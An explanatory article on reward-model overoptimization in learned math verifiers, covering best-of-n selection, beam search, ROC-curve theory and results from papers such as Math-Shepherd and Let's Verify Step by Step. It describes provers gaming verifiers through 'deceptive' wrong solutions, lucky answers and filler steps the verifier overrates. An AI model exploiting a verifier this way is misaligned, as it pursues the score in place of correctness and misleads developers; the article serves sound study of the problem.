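# How learned verifiers are exploited: reward-model overoptimization in outcome and process verifiers

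## Learned verifiers, proxy reward and gold reward

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model, usually a language model, that estimates whether a solution to a problem, or a single step of one, is correct. Language models can write hundreds of candidate solutions to a mathematics problem far faster than people can check them, so developers use a verifier to choose among the candidates, or they train the solution-writing model to get high scores from the verifier. Both uses substitute the verifier's score for correctness. Correctness usually rises with the score at first, but under heavier selection or longer training it can stall or fall while the score keeps climbing. Reward models trained on human preferences show the same pattern, which researchers call reward-model overoptimization.

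*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Hungarian national high-school exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the student must find the thirteenth term. Adding the seventh term doesn't change the sum, so that term is zero, the sequence falls by 3 each time, and the thirteenth term is −18. A language model wrote 256 solutions and a verifier scored them. One correct solution scored 0.73, but a solution that made an error adding the first six terms and answered −8 scored 0.84 and was selected.

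### Prover, verifier and the two rewards

The model that writes the solutions is the prover (many papers say "generator"). The verifier that made this mistake is an outcome verifier, a learned model that gives one score or verdict to a whole solution. A process verifier, also called a process reward model, scores each step. Wang, Li and colleagues ran one on the same two solutions. It scored the printed steps of the correct solution between 0.85 and 0.99. In the wrong solution, it gave 0.99 to the harmless opening line, 0.53 to the faulty sum and 0.38 to later steps that build on it. To rank whole solutions with a process verifier, the step scores must be combined into one number. Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest step score, while Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct.

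The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives. The gold reward is the trusted measure that the proxy stands in for. Here it comes from a comparison with the known answer, and elsewhere from a much stronger judge or a person who reads the solution line by line.

A false positive is a wrong solution or step that the verifier accepts or scores highly. Process verifiers produce them too. In one problem that Lightman and colleagues print, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of five different colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the prover has to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The process verifier accepted a step in which the prover counted five favorable outcomes, one per color. There are ten, because Bob's bag then holds two balls of the color Alice moved, so the probability is 1/3 rather than 1/6.

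The simplest way to optimize against a verifier is best-of-n, which samples n solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. This leaves the prover unchanged. The exam example used n = 256.

In reinforcement learning, the prover writes solutions, the verifier scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the prover's weights so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. The prover is then called the policy, and the version before any optimization is the base policy. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that this amplifies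 whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

KL divergence measures how far the optimized prover's output distribution has moved from the base policy's. For a problem x, with π the optimized prover and π₀ the base policy, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over solutions y written by π of [ ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. At one nat, the optimized prover's solutions are on (geometric) average about 2.7 times more likely than they were under the base policy. Many training runs subtract a small multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point; Wang, Li and colleagues set the multiplier to 0.04.

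### Training an outcome verifier

Later work adopted the procedure in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions, and used the roughly 7,500 training problems as follows.

1. Fine-tune a language model on the written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. This is the prover.
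2. Sample 100 solutions from it for every training problem, and label each one correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. That makes about 750,000 labeled solutions.
3. Train a second model on these for one epoch to output the probability that a solution is correct.

Training stopped at two epochs because the chance that at least one of 100 samples is right peaks within the first few epochs. After that, the prover becomes overconfident and its samples become less varied.

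The verifier starts as a copy of the prover with a small extra output, and it makes an estimate after every token (a word or piece of a word). It is still an outcome verifier because every token in a solution has the same training target, the label of the whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a version that makes a single estimate at the end. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted. They guess that estimating after every token pushes the model toward judging the reasoning instead of memorizing the right answers.

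At test time, the prover generates 100 solutions and the system selects the one with the highest verifier score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter prover and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered without a verifier. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400 per problem, then started to fall.

Some of the solutions that verifiers rank first are clearly wrong. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff should get 80. The solution that the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked first gives Brad all 100 dollars and Jeff 400. Cobbe and colleagues note that verifiers occasionally make this mistake, attaching a quantity to the wrong person or thing. If a verifier reliably scores one kind of wrong solution too high, it has a blind spot, which matters more than an occasional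 false positive because a prover can learn to produce that kind of solution.

### Where step labels come from

Comparing final answers doesn't label the individual steps of a solution, so a process verifier needs another source of labels, such as human annotators. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their annotators marked steps positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. In the main phase of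 the work, they stopped at the first negative step.

Labor on that scale is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues replaced it with continuations. They cut a solution off after the step in question, have a model finish it several times, and count how often the finished solutions reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches that answer and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is the fraction that do. If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Hard labels from four continuations matched the researchers' own labels on 86 percent of 160 steps. Using more continuations made the hard labels less accurate, probably because it raised the chance that at least one would reach the answer by luck after a bad step.

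The method requires a lot of computation because every step needs its own batch of continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this computation with a binary search for the first error. If continuations from the middle of a solution still reach the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. For a solution of M steps with k continuations at each point tested, the computation grows with k log M instead of kM.

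In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team argue that labels based on continuations train a verifier to predict eventual success rather than judge whether a step is correct, since a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right step. The team labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with continuations and once with a language model as judge. They tested the resulting verifiers on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first faulty step or report that there is none. The verifier trained on continuation labels scored 40.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, and the one trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5. A verifier trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as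 many solutions.

### How a verifier differs from a preference reward model

Chatbot developers commonly train reward models on pairs of responses of which a person preferred one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set the two training objectives side by side. The usual preference loss is

−log σ( R(preferred) − R(rejected) ),

where R is the model's score and σ squashes the difference into a probability. Only differences between scores count: add 5 to every score and the loss stays the same. An outcome verifier typically minimizes

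−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ],

where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and r is the verifier's score between 0 and 1. Here the score has a meaning of its own, as an estimated probability of being correct.

Proxy and gold reward can be compared on one scale. If the solutions chosen by best-of-n selection have an average verifier score of 0.90, and 70 percent of them match the answer key, the proxy–gold gap is 0.20. An answer key is often enough to measure gold reward in mathematics. For a preference reward model, the trusted measure would be a large number of new human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people in their 2022 experiments on overoptimization.

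A verifier can be too generous even before optimization. Lightman and colleagues, for example, found that their large process verifier leaned slightly toward positive labels. How much the gap between proxy and gold reward grows under optimization is therefore more informative than its size at any one point.

Answer checks also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. According to the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based checkers in mathematics are right at least 99 percent of the time when they accept an answer, but they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. This lowers measured gold reward and so exaggerates the gap between proxy and gold reward by some points. A constant rate of such mistakes cannot by itself make gold reward rise and then fall, but a prover that drifts toward odd formats during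 training could produce a spurious fall.

Learned verifiers err much more often. Some mainly accept wrong solutions, while others mainly reject right ones. On a test set of 500 MATH problems, one language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong solutions and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. A specialized reward model, tested on different data, accepted 2.0 percent of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2 percent of the right ones.

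### Right answer or right reasoning

A solution can match the answer key even when its reasoning is wrong. Uesato and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, which asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculates 6 masks a day, then multiplies by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day", and gets the correct answer, 12. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases by type. In one, the solution finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the final answer is still correct because the question asks only for the absolute value of x. In another, which gives the paper its title, a muddled derivation jumps to the correct number without justification.

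These solutions are false positives if the gold reward requires correct reasoning, but not if it requires only a correct answer. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, has a separate subset of solutions with correct results and flawed derivations to test whether verifiers accept them.

The choice of gold reward can change a comparison considerably. Uesato and colleagues compared two provers with similar final-answer accuracy. One, trained to imitate human-written solutions, answered 77.7 percent of the problems correctly. The other, trained by reinforcement learning from final-answer checks alone, answered 76.5 percent correctly. Among the solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one faulty step in 11.4 percent of the first prover's and 19.8 percent of the second's. The first prover therefore gave both a correct answer and sound reasoning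 on about 69 percent of the problems, and the second on about 61 percent. This gap is a rough estimate because the raters often disagreed with each other.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking of verifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, continuation labels produced the worst verifier at finding faulty steps but the best at best-of-8 selection graded by final answer (65.9 percent, against 65.3 for the judge's labels and 64.9 for human ones). The best-of-8 differences are small. But when the answer key is the gold reward, marking down lucky solutions, which reach the correct answer through faulty steps, doesn't improve a verifier's score and may even lower it. Lucky solutions are common enough to matter, and Zhang and colleagues found that their share among correct answers grows as problems get harder. Process verifiers already released by other groups caught between 10 and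 28 percent of them on average, while the Qwen team's own two caught 54 and 58 percent.

Outcome verifiers judge individual steps somewhat better than their training labels would suggest. Uesato and colleagues trained one only on whether final answers were correct. Its step-by-step estimates agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They also warn that the result may be specific to this kind of mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to correct answers.

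### Overoptimization and mere shortfall

The gap between proxy and gold reward can grow even when optimization is doing no harm. The invented numbers below show one trajectory for the proxy reward and three possible trajectories for the gold reward.

| Optimization | Proxy reward | Gold: shortfall | Gold: plateau | Gold: overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
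| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Heavy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

In a shortfall, the gold reward rises less than the proxy reward but keeps rising, so further optimization still helps. On a plateau, further optimization no longer raises the gold reward. In overoptimization, further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. The peak is the amount of optimization at which the gold reward is highest, and a developer would have done better to stop there. (Gupta and Joshi also use the term "plateau", but call overoptimization "divergence".) The gap between proxy and gold reward widens in all three cases, so only the gold curve distinguishes them.

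Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, measured a related shortfall, with the answer key as the proxy and human reading as gold. They had reward models select among growing numbers of samples, graded the chosen solutions by final answer, and then had people check the reasoning. Both accuracies generally rose with the number of samples, but the hand-checked accuracy stayed lower throughout, so more sampling did not remove the flawed solutions. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, saw accuracy fall beyond 400 samples. This is overoptimization proper, and it appeared even with the more lenient gold reward, the final answer.

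## Why picking the highest score favors the verifier's mistakes

Best-of-n selection picks the solution with the highest verifier score. A solution can score high because it is correct or because the verifier overrates it, and the winner among many candidates has usually benefited from both. Its score therefore tends to be too high. Accuracy may also fall, as Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples, depending on which solutions the verifier overrates.

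### Errors unrelated to quality

In the simplest model, the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus noise Z, and the noise has nothing to do with the gold reward. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among solutions with proxy reward x, the average gold reward is then

E[X | X + Z = x] = x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance. If gold reward and noise both have variance 1, the fraction is one half. A solution that scores 3 has an average gold reward of 1.5, and luck accounts for the rest.

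With these variances, the winner among 10 samples has an average proxy reward of 2.18 and an average gold reward of 1.09. These averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77 for 100 samples, and to 4.58 and 2.29 for 1,000. The gap between proxy and gold reward more than doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29, but the gold reward keeps rising. With a noisier verifier, the expected gold reward is a smaller fraction of the proxy reward (one tenth, if the noise has nine times the variance of the gold reward), but that fraction is never negative. The gold reward therefore falls short of the proxy reward, but this is not overoptimization, because a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward.

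Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and draw the same conclusion. In their experiments with preference reward models, however, the gold reward did fall, so they infer that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or something else caused the fall. They mainly suspect that selection favors responses unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable.

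One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. But the gold reward on a single question doesn't always fall as the number of samples grows. Among 30,000 samples, the top-scoring answer was about potholes, and its gold reward was slightly higher than the sponge answer's.

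The assumption of normal noise matters. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the prover is right 30 percent of the time, and the noise follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. Of the solutions that score about 1.6, 53 percent are correct. Extremely high scores are almost entirely noise, so the share of correct solutions among them drops back toward 30 percent. As n grows, best-of-n accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls back toward 30 percent. It can't fall below that, because noise that is independent of correctness gives wrong solutions no advantage. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the verifier systematically scores some wrong solutions above the correct ones.

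### A rare blind spot

Suppose a prover writes a correct solution with probability 0.3, an ordinary wrong one with probability 0.699, and a deceptive wrong one with probability 0.001. "Deceptive" here means only that the solution fools the verifier. The verifier ranks deceptive solutions above correct ones and correct ones above ordinary wrong ones.

Best-of-n returns a correct solution when the n samples include no deceptive solution and at least one correct one. The chance of no deceptive solution is 0.999^n. From this, subtract the chance that all n are ordinary wrong solutions, 0.699^n:

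accuracy = 0.999^n − 0.699^n.

The last column of the table assumes that the verifier gives deceptive solutions 0.99, correct ones 0.90 and ordinary wrong ones 0.20.

| n | Winner is correct | Winner is ordinary wrong | Winner is deceptive | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.757 | 0.239 | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.90 |
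| 100 | 0.905 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.96 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 16. Up to that point, extra samples help mostly by making it more likely that at least one solution is correct. Beyond it, the samples almost certainly include a correct solution already, and each extra one mainly adds another chance of a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. At n = 1,000, accuracy is barely better than with a single sample, while the proxy reward is at its highest.

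Ordinary tests of the verifier would hardly reveal the problem. With a threshold between 0.20 and 0.90, it classifies 99.9 percent of random solutions correctly. Given one random correct solution and one random wrong one, it scores the correct one higher 99.86 percent of the time. A test set of 500 random solutions has a 61 percent chance of containing no deceptive solutions, in which case the verifier makes no mistakes. Average accuracy weights each kind of mistake by how often the prover makes it, whereas best-of-n with a large n depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring solutions. If a rare class of solutions ranks highest, selection multiplies its frequency by almost n until the class begins to dominate. Best-of-n can't multiply any solution's probability by more than n, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

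The decline depends on deceptive solutions scoring *above* correct ones. If the two merely tied and the system broke ties at random, accuracy would level off at 0.3/0.301, or 99.7 percent. Accuracy also levels off when the verifier can only accept or reject. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that picks at random among the accepted solutions. False positives lower its accuracy by at most n times the false positive rate, so with small n it performs almost as if the verifier made none. With large n, its accuracy reaches a ceiling. In the example, ignoring the verifier's finer distinctions among high-scoring solutions would make accuracy level off instead of decline.

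### What the ROC curve determines

We can extend this reasoning to any verifier with its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If we accept every solution that scores at or above a threshold, the true positive rate T is the share of correct solutions accepted, and the false positive rate F is the share of wrong ones accepted. As the threshold drops from the top of the scale to the bottom, both rates rise from 0 to 1, and the curve plots T against F. The area under the curve is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one.

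In the example, that area is 0.9986, close to the maximum of 1, but the strictest thresholds accept only deceptive solutions, which make up 1/700 of the wrong ones. T therefore stays at 0 until F reaches 1/700, then jumps to 1.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-n accuracy on a given problem depends only on this curve and the base accuracy p, the chance that a single sample is correct:

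accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF,

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Here ψ(F) is the probability that a random solution scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F. The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong solution is picked. On average, n(1 − p) of the n samples are wrong, and each is picked only if the other n − 1 all score lower. For the three kinds of solution above, the integral again gives 0.999^n − 0.699^n.

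When n is large, ψ(F)^(n−1) is close to zero except where ψ is almost 1, which is near F = 0. Only the start of the curve still matters. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, accuracy tends to

ps / (ps + 1 − p).

A slope of s = 10 means that a correct solution is ten times as likely as a wrong one to reach the very highest scores. With p = 0.3, accuracy tends to 0.81. A slope of 100 gives 0.98, a slope of 1 gives 0.30 (no better than a random pick), and a slope of 0, as in the example, gives 0. Harder problems need a much larger slope to reach the same accuracy. With p = 0.01, even a slope of 100 gives only 0.50. Accuracy tends to 1 if some fixed share of correct solutions outscores every wrong one.

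Dorner and colleagues also show that best-of-n accuracy never falls as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. Equivalently, a higher score never makes a solution less likely to be correct. The verifier in the example violates this condition only at the very top of its scale, which is enough to allow overoptimization.

### Why small samples don't predict large ones

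Going from one sample to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the whole curve. In the example, the gain is 0.2094, compared with 0.2100 for a perfect verifier. Results at small n therefore depend on how well the verifier separates correct samples from wrong ones overall, but at very large n they depend only on its highest scores.

Dorner and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. If a verifier's best-of-n accuracy tends to a limit below 1 as n grows, two other verifiers can match its accuracy up to any chosen n as closely as desired, even though the accuracy of one tends to 0 and that of the other tends to 1. They construct the first by setting T to zero wherever F is at most some tiny δ. This changes accuracy at n by at most n(1 − p)δ, but drives it to zero as n grows. The deceptive class applies this construction to a perfect verifier, with δ =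 1/700. At n = 16 the bound on the loss is 0.016, and the actual loss is just under that.

Knowing that the curve is concave would rule out a decline, but it wouldn't show how high accuracy will go. A developer who has seen accuracy improve steadily up to n = 16 therefore can't tell from those results alone what will happen at n = 1,000.

### Rejection sampling

Another way to use the same verifier is rejection sampling, in which the system draws solutions one at a time and returns the first that reaches a fixed threshold. Its accuracy is the share of correct solutions among those above the threshold,

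pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

and it needs 1 / (pT + (1 − p)F) samples on average. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. The advantage disappears as the number of samples grows, and both methods tend to the same limit.

Rejection sampling saves computation because it samples only until it finds a good solution. With a perfect verifier and a 0.3 chance that each sample is correct, it is always right and takes 3.3 samples on average, while best-of-4 is right 76 percent of the time. It also does well in the three-class example, although the curve there isn't concave. A threshold just below the score of correct solutions gives 99.7 percent accuracy with 3.3 samples on average, which is higher than the peak accuracy of best-of-n, reached at n = 16.

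However, rejection sampling fails if the threshold is too high. If the threshold is above the scores of correct solutions but below those of deceptive ones, the system draws 1,000 samples on average and always returns a deceptive one. So rejection sampling can also overoptimize, through the threshold instead of n. It is also harder to run in parallel, and the developer can't fix the number of samples in advance.

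Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both provers and verifiers. The verifiers were general-purpose language models prompted to reason about a solution and score it from 0 to 10. The researchers usually averaged five scores per solution. For each of a handful of GSM8K questions, they drew 1,000 solutions, estimated the ROC curve, and compared predicted with simulated accuracy. The two agreed closely, but this mostly confirms the algebra, since each question's curve and simulations used the same 1,000 solutions.

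A verifier's best-of-n accuracy with few samples did not reliably predict its accuracy with many. On one question, several verifiers had almost identical accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter verifier performed equally well with few samples but not with many. Rejection sampling beat best-of-n at equal compute on both GSM8K and MATH problems, but the gap closed at higher sample counts.

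The theorems apply to one problem at a time. A benchmark averages over problems with different base accuracies and ROC curves, so its overall accuracy can look flat while accuracy on some problems is falling sharply.

### The best correct solution against the best wrong one

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring wrong one. Selection succeeds if the correct one scores higher. If each sample is correct with probability p, n samples contain about np correct solutions and n(1 − p) wrong ones. With many samples, the outcome depends on how common very high scores are in each group, meaning the upper tails of the two score distributions.

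Suppose the scores of correct solutions are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and the scores of wrong solutions are normally distributed with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the standard deviation matters more as n grows. If correct solutions score higher on average but wrong ones vary more (μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c), the accuracy of picking the highest score first rises with n and eventually falls toward zero.

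When noise is independent of correctness, it spreads the scores of correct and wrong solutions equally, so normally distributed noise alone can't produce a decline in accuracy. When the scores of wrong solutions vary more, the ROC curve leaves the origin with slope 0.

Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the two maximums equal:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000, so a small error in measuring them can change the estimate greatly. The formula gives roughly the point where wrong solutions catch up. This may not be exactly the peak, but the two were close in the paper's simulations with normally distributed scores.

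Accuracy can also fall at first and then recover as more samples are drawn. A second sample raises accuracy if a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. If that happens less than half the time, the second sample lowers accuracy, but accuracy recovers with more samples if the scores of correct solutions have the heavier upper tail.

Even when accuracy approaches 1 with an imperfect verifier, it usually does so slowly. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.3, every two extra samples roughly halve the chance of failure. In the cases that Yano and colleagues analyze, the chance of failure shrinks roughly as a power of n, so halving it requires multiplying the number of samples by some factor rather than adding a fixed number.

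To check whether real scores show the dangerous pattern, one study ran six reward models on 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-prover pairs in mathematics and programming. Correct solutions had the higher average score in about 89 percent of the cases tallied. Wrong solutions often had the larger variance, though not for every reward model, and in some settings accuracy fell as n grew.

That is suggestive, but these were general-purpose reward models, not verifiers trained on correctness labels, and variance measures the upper tail only indirectly. The scores of wrong solutions can vary more because some are gibberish and score very low, which doesn't hurt best-of-n. A dangerous upper tail can also add very little to the variance. If the scores of the ordinary wrong solutions in the three-class example had a standard deviation of 0.100, adding the deceptive ones would raise it only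 to about 0.104.

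## Best-of-n and guided search: what experiments found

Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy on GSM8K peak at 400 samples with a 6-billion-parameter prover and an outcome verifier of the same size. They attribute the later decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find. In most of their experiments they used 100 samples, which gave most of the gain with modest compute.

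They also got more out of a large sample by letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote and returning the most common final answer, rather than just returning the top-ranked solution. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 samples, and the best number rose to about 30 with 3,200 samples.

The earlier example with a rare deceptive class shows why the number of voters should grow. At n = 1,000, the samples include one deceptive solution on average, and the top-ranked solution is correct only 37 percent of the time. If the top three vote, deceptive solutions can win only when there are at least two of them, so accuracy is at least 74 percent. If the top 30 vote, accuracy is almost 100 percent. But too many voters would bring ordinary wrong solutions back into the vote, and if every sample votes, the verifier has no effect on the result.

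### Outcome and process verifiers with up to 1,860 samples

Lightman and colleagues compared both kinds of verifier at larger n. Their prover was a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to write one step per line. It wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the researchers graded the selected solutions by final answer.

The process verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems at n = 1,860. It beat the outcome verifier and a plain majority vote at every n, and its lead widened as n grew. The outcome verifier was only slightly better than the majority vote. Multiplying the step scores worked about as well as taking the lowest one, and counting neutral steps as correct also made little difference. All four combinations scored between 77.4 and 78.2 percent.

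The process verifier could find rare correct solutions, as it did on one hand-picked problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The prover succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so the 1,860 samples would include about two correct solutions, and the verifier ranked a correct one first. Weighting votes by a verifier's scores can help when it ranks wrong solutions at the top, but with this verifier it brought no noticeable improvement over taking the top-ranked solution.

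Neither verifier's overall accuracy declined as n grew. Lightman and colleagues also split the problems into five groups by how often the prover solved them. In the easiest group, the outcome verifier's accuracy fell slightly with larger n, while the process verifier's did not. This decline did not show in the overall average because extra samples helped most in the hardest group.

The two verifiers had different training data, which complicates the comparison. The outcome verifier was trained on 100 random solutions per problem. The process verifier was trained on about a tenth as many solutions, but most of these were wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly. Best-of-n tends to select this kind of solution, so the training data may explain part of the process verifier's robustness.

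To separate the two factors, the researchers trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of solutions. The large process verifier labeled either each step or the solution as a whole. At best-of-500, the small verifiers trained on step labels still did better than those trained on whole-solution labels, at every amount of training data tested. Step labels themselves therefore help, at least when they come from a good process verifier.

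The large verifiers also chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams. The process verifier was right on 72.9 percent of the questions, the outcome verifier on 63.8 percent and the majority vote on 61.3 percent. The outcome verifier beat the majority vote overall only because it did better on contest problems (49.1 percent against 32.8). It did worse than the vote on the Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, by 11 points in calculus. Picking the solution with the highest verifier score can therefore be less accurate than taking a majority vote, even at a moderate n.

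### Why beam search optimizes harder

Best-of-n applies the verifier to finished solutions. Beam search applies it at every step:

1. Sample K candidates for the first step.
2. Score them and keep the best b.
3. Continue each of these with K/b different next steps, which gives K candidates again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the b surviving solutions are complete.

In beam search with b = 1 and K = 8, the prover writes about as much text as in best-of-8. Best-of-8 can make a solution at most 8 times as likely, but beam search can make *each step* up to 8 times as likely, so a ten-step solution can become up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely.

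Suppose the verifier overrates a certain kind of filler step, and the prover writes such a step 20 percent of the time, whatever came before. The prover would write a ten-step solution made entirely of filler about once in 10 million attempts, so best-of-8 would return such a solution less than once in a million runs. In beam search with eight candidates per step, at least one candidate is filler 83 percent of the time, so the search produces ten filler steps in a row 16 percent of the time.

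Beam search also permanently discards partial solutions. In best-of-n, underrating one correct solution does little harm if another scores well. But if the verifier in beam search ranks b unsound openings above every sound one, the search can recover only if the prover later corrects the error in an opening that was kept.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a selection step can handle before it starts to do harm. In their model, one correct candidate competes with n − 1 wrong ones. The correct candidate is better by Δ, and every score has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), and this equals Δ when

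n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) ).

The limit is about 16 candidates if Δ is 2.33σ and about 91 if it is 3σ. This result depends heavily on the assumption that there is always exactly one correct candidate, so every added candidate is wrong. If the share of correct candidates stayed the same, equal normal noise would cause no decline. Dalal and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a worst case.

They tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three provers of 7 to 8 billion parameters and up to 16 candidates per step. With the Math-Shepherd process verifier, the widest search beat unguided sampling for all three provers, raising accuracy from 42.3 to 51.2 percent for the weakest and from 71.7 to 75.1 percent for the strongest. When they instead scored candidates by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is under the prover's own probabilities, accuracy stayed flat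 for one prover and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. If accuracy with the process verifier peaks, it does so beyond 16 candidates per step. The researchers stopped at 16 because a single run on one subject already took about a week on one GPU.

### Easy problems, hard problems and degenerate solutions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, searched more widely, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* as the prover and the same 500 MATH problems. They first trained a process verifier on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, but even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspect this happened because the labeled solutions came from GPT-4 and differ from PaLM 2's. They then trained another process verifier on labels from continuations and used its scores in the search experiments.

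At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. Beam search produced some degenerate solutions, which either ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information or were only one or two steps long.

A third method, lookahead search, has the prover write up to k further steps before the verifier scores a candidate. It generally did worst at equal compute budgets, even though the extra steps should make the scores more accurate. Snell and colleagues attribute this to exploitation of the verifier, since lookahead is the most powerful of the three methods. But lookahead also uses k + 1 times as much compute per solution, so it explores fewer solutions within the same budget, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

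The results depended strongly on problem difficulty, which the researchers measured by the prover's success rate over 2,048 samples. In the two easiest of five difficulty groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n in the next two groups, and no method made much progress in the hardest. The prover already finds correct solutions to easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies whatever the verifier wrongly rewards, but it needs the verifier's guidance to solve harder ones. By choosing the search method according to difficulty, the researchers nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the samples (16 instead of 64, for example).

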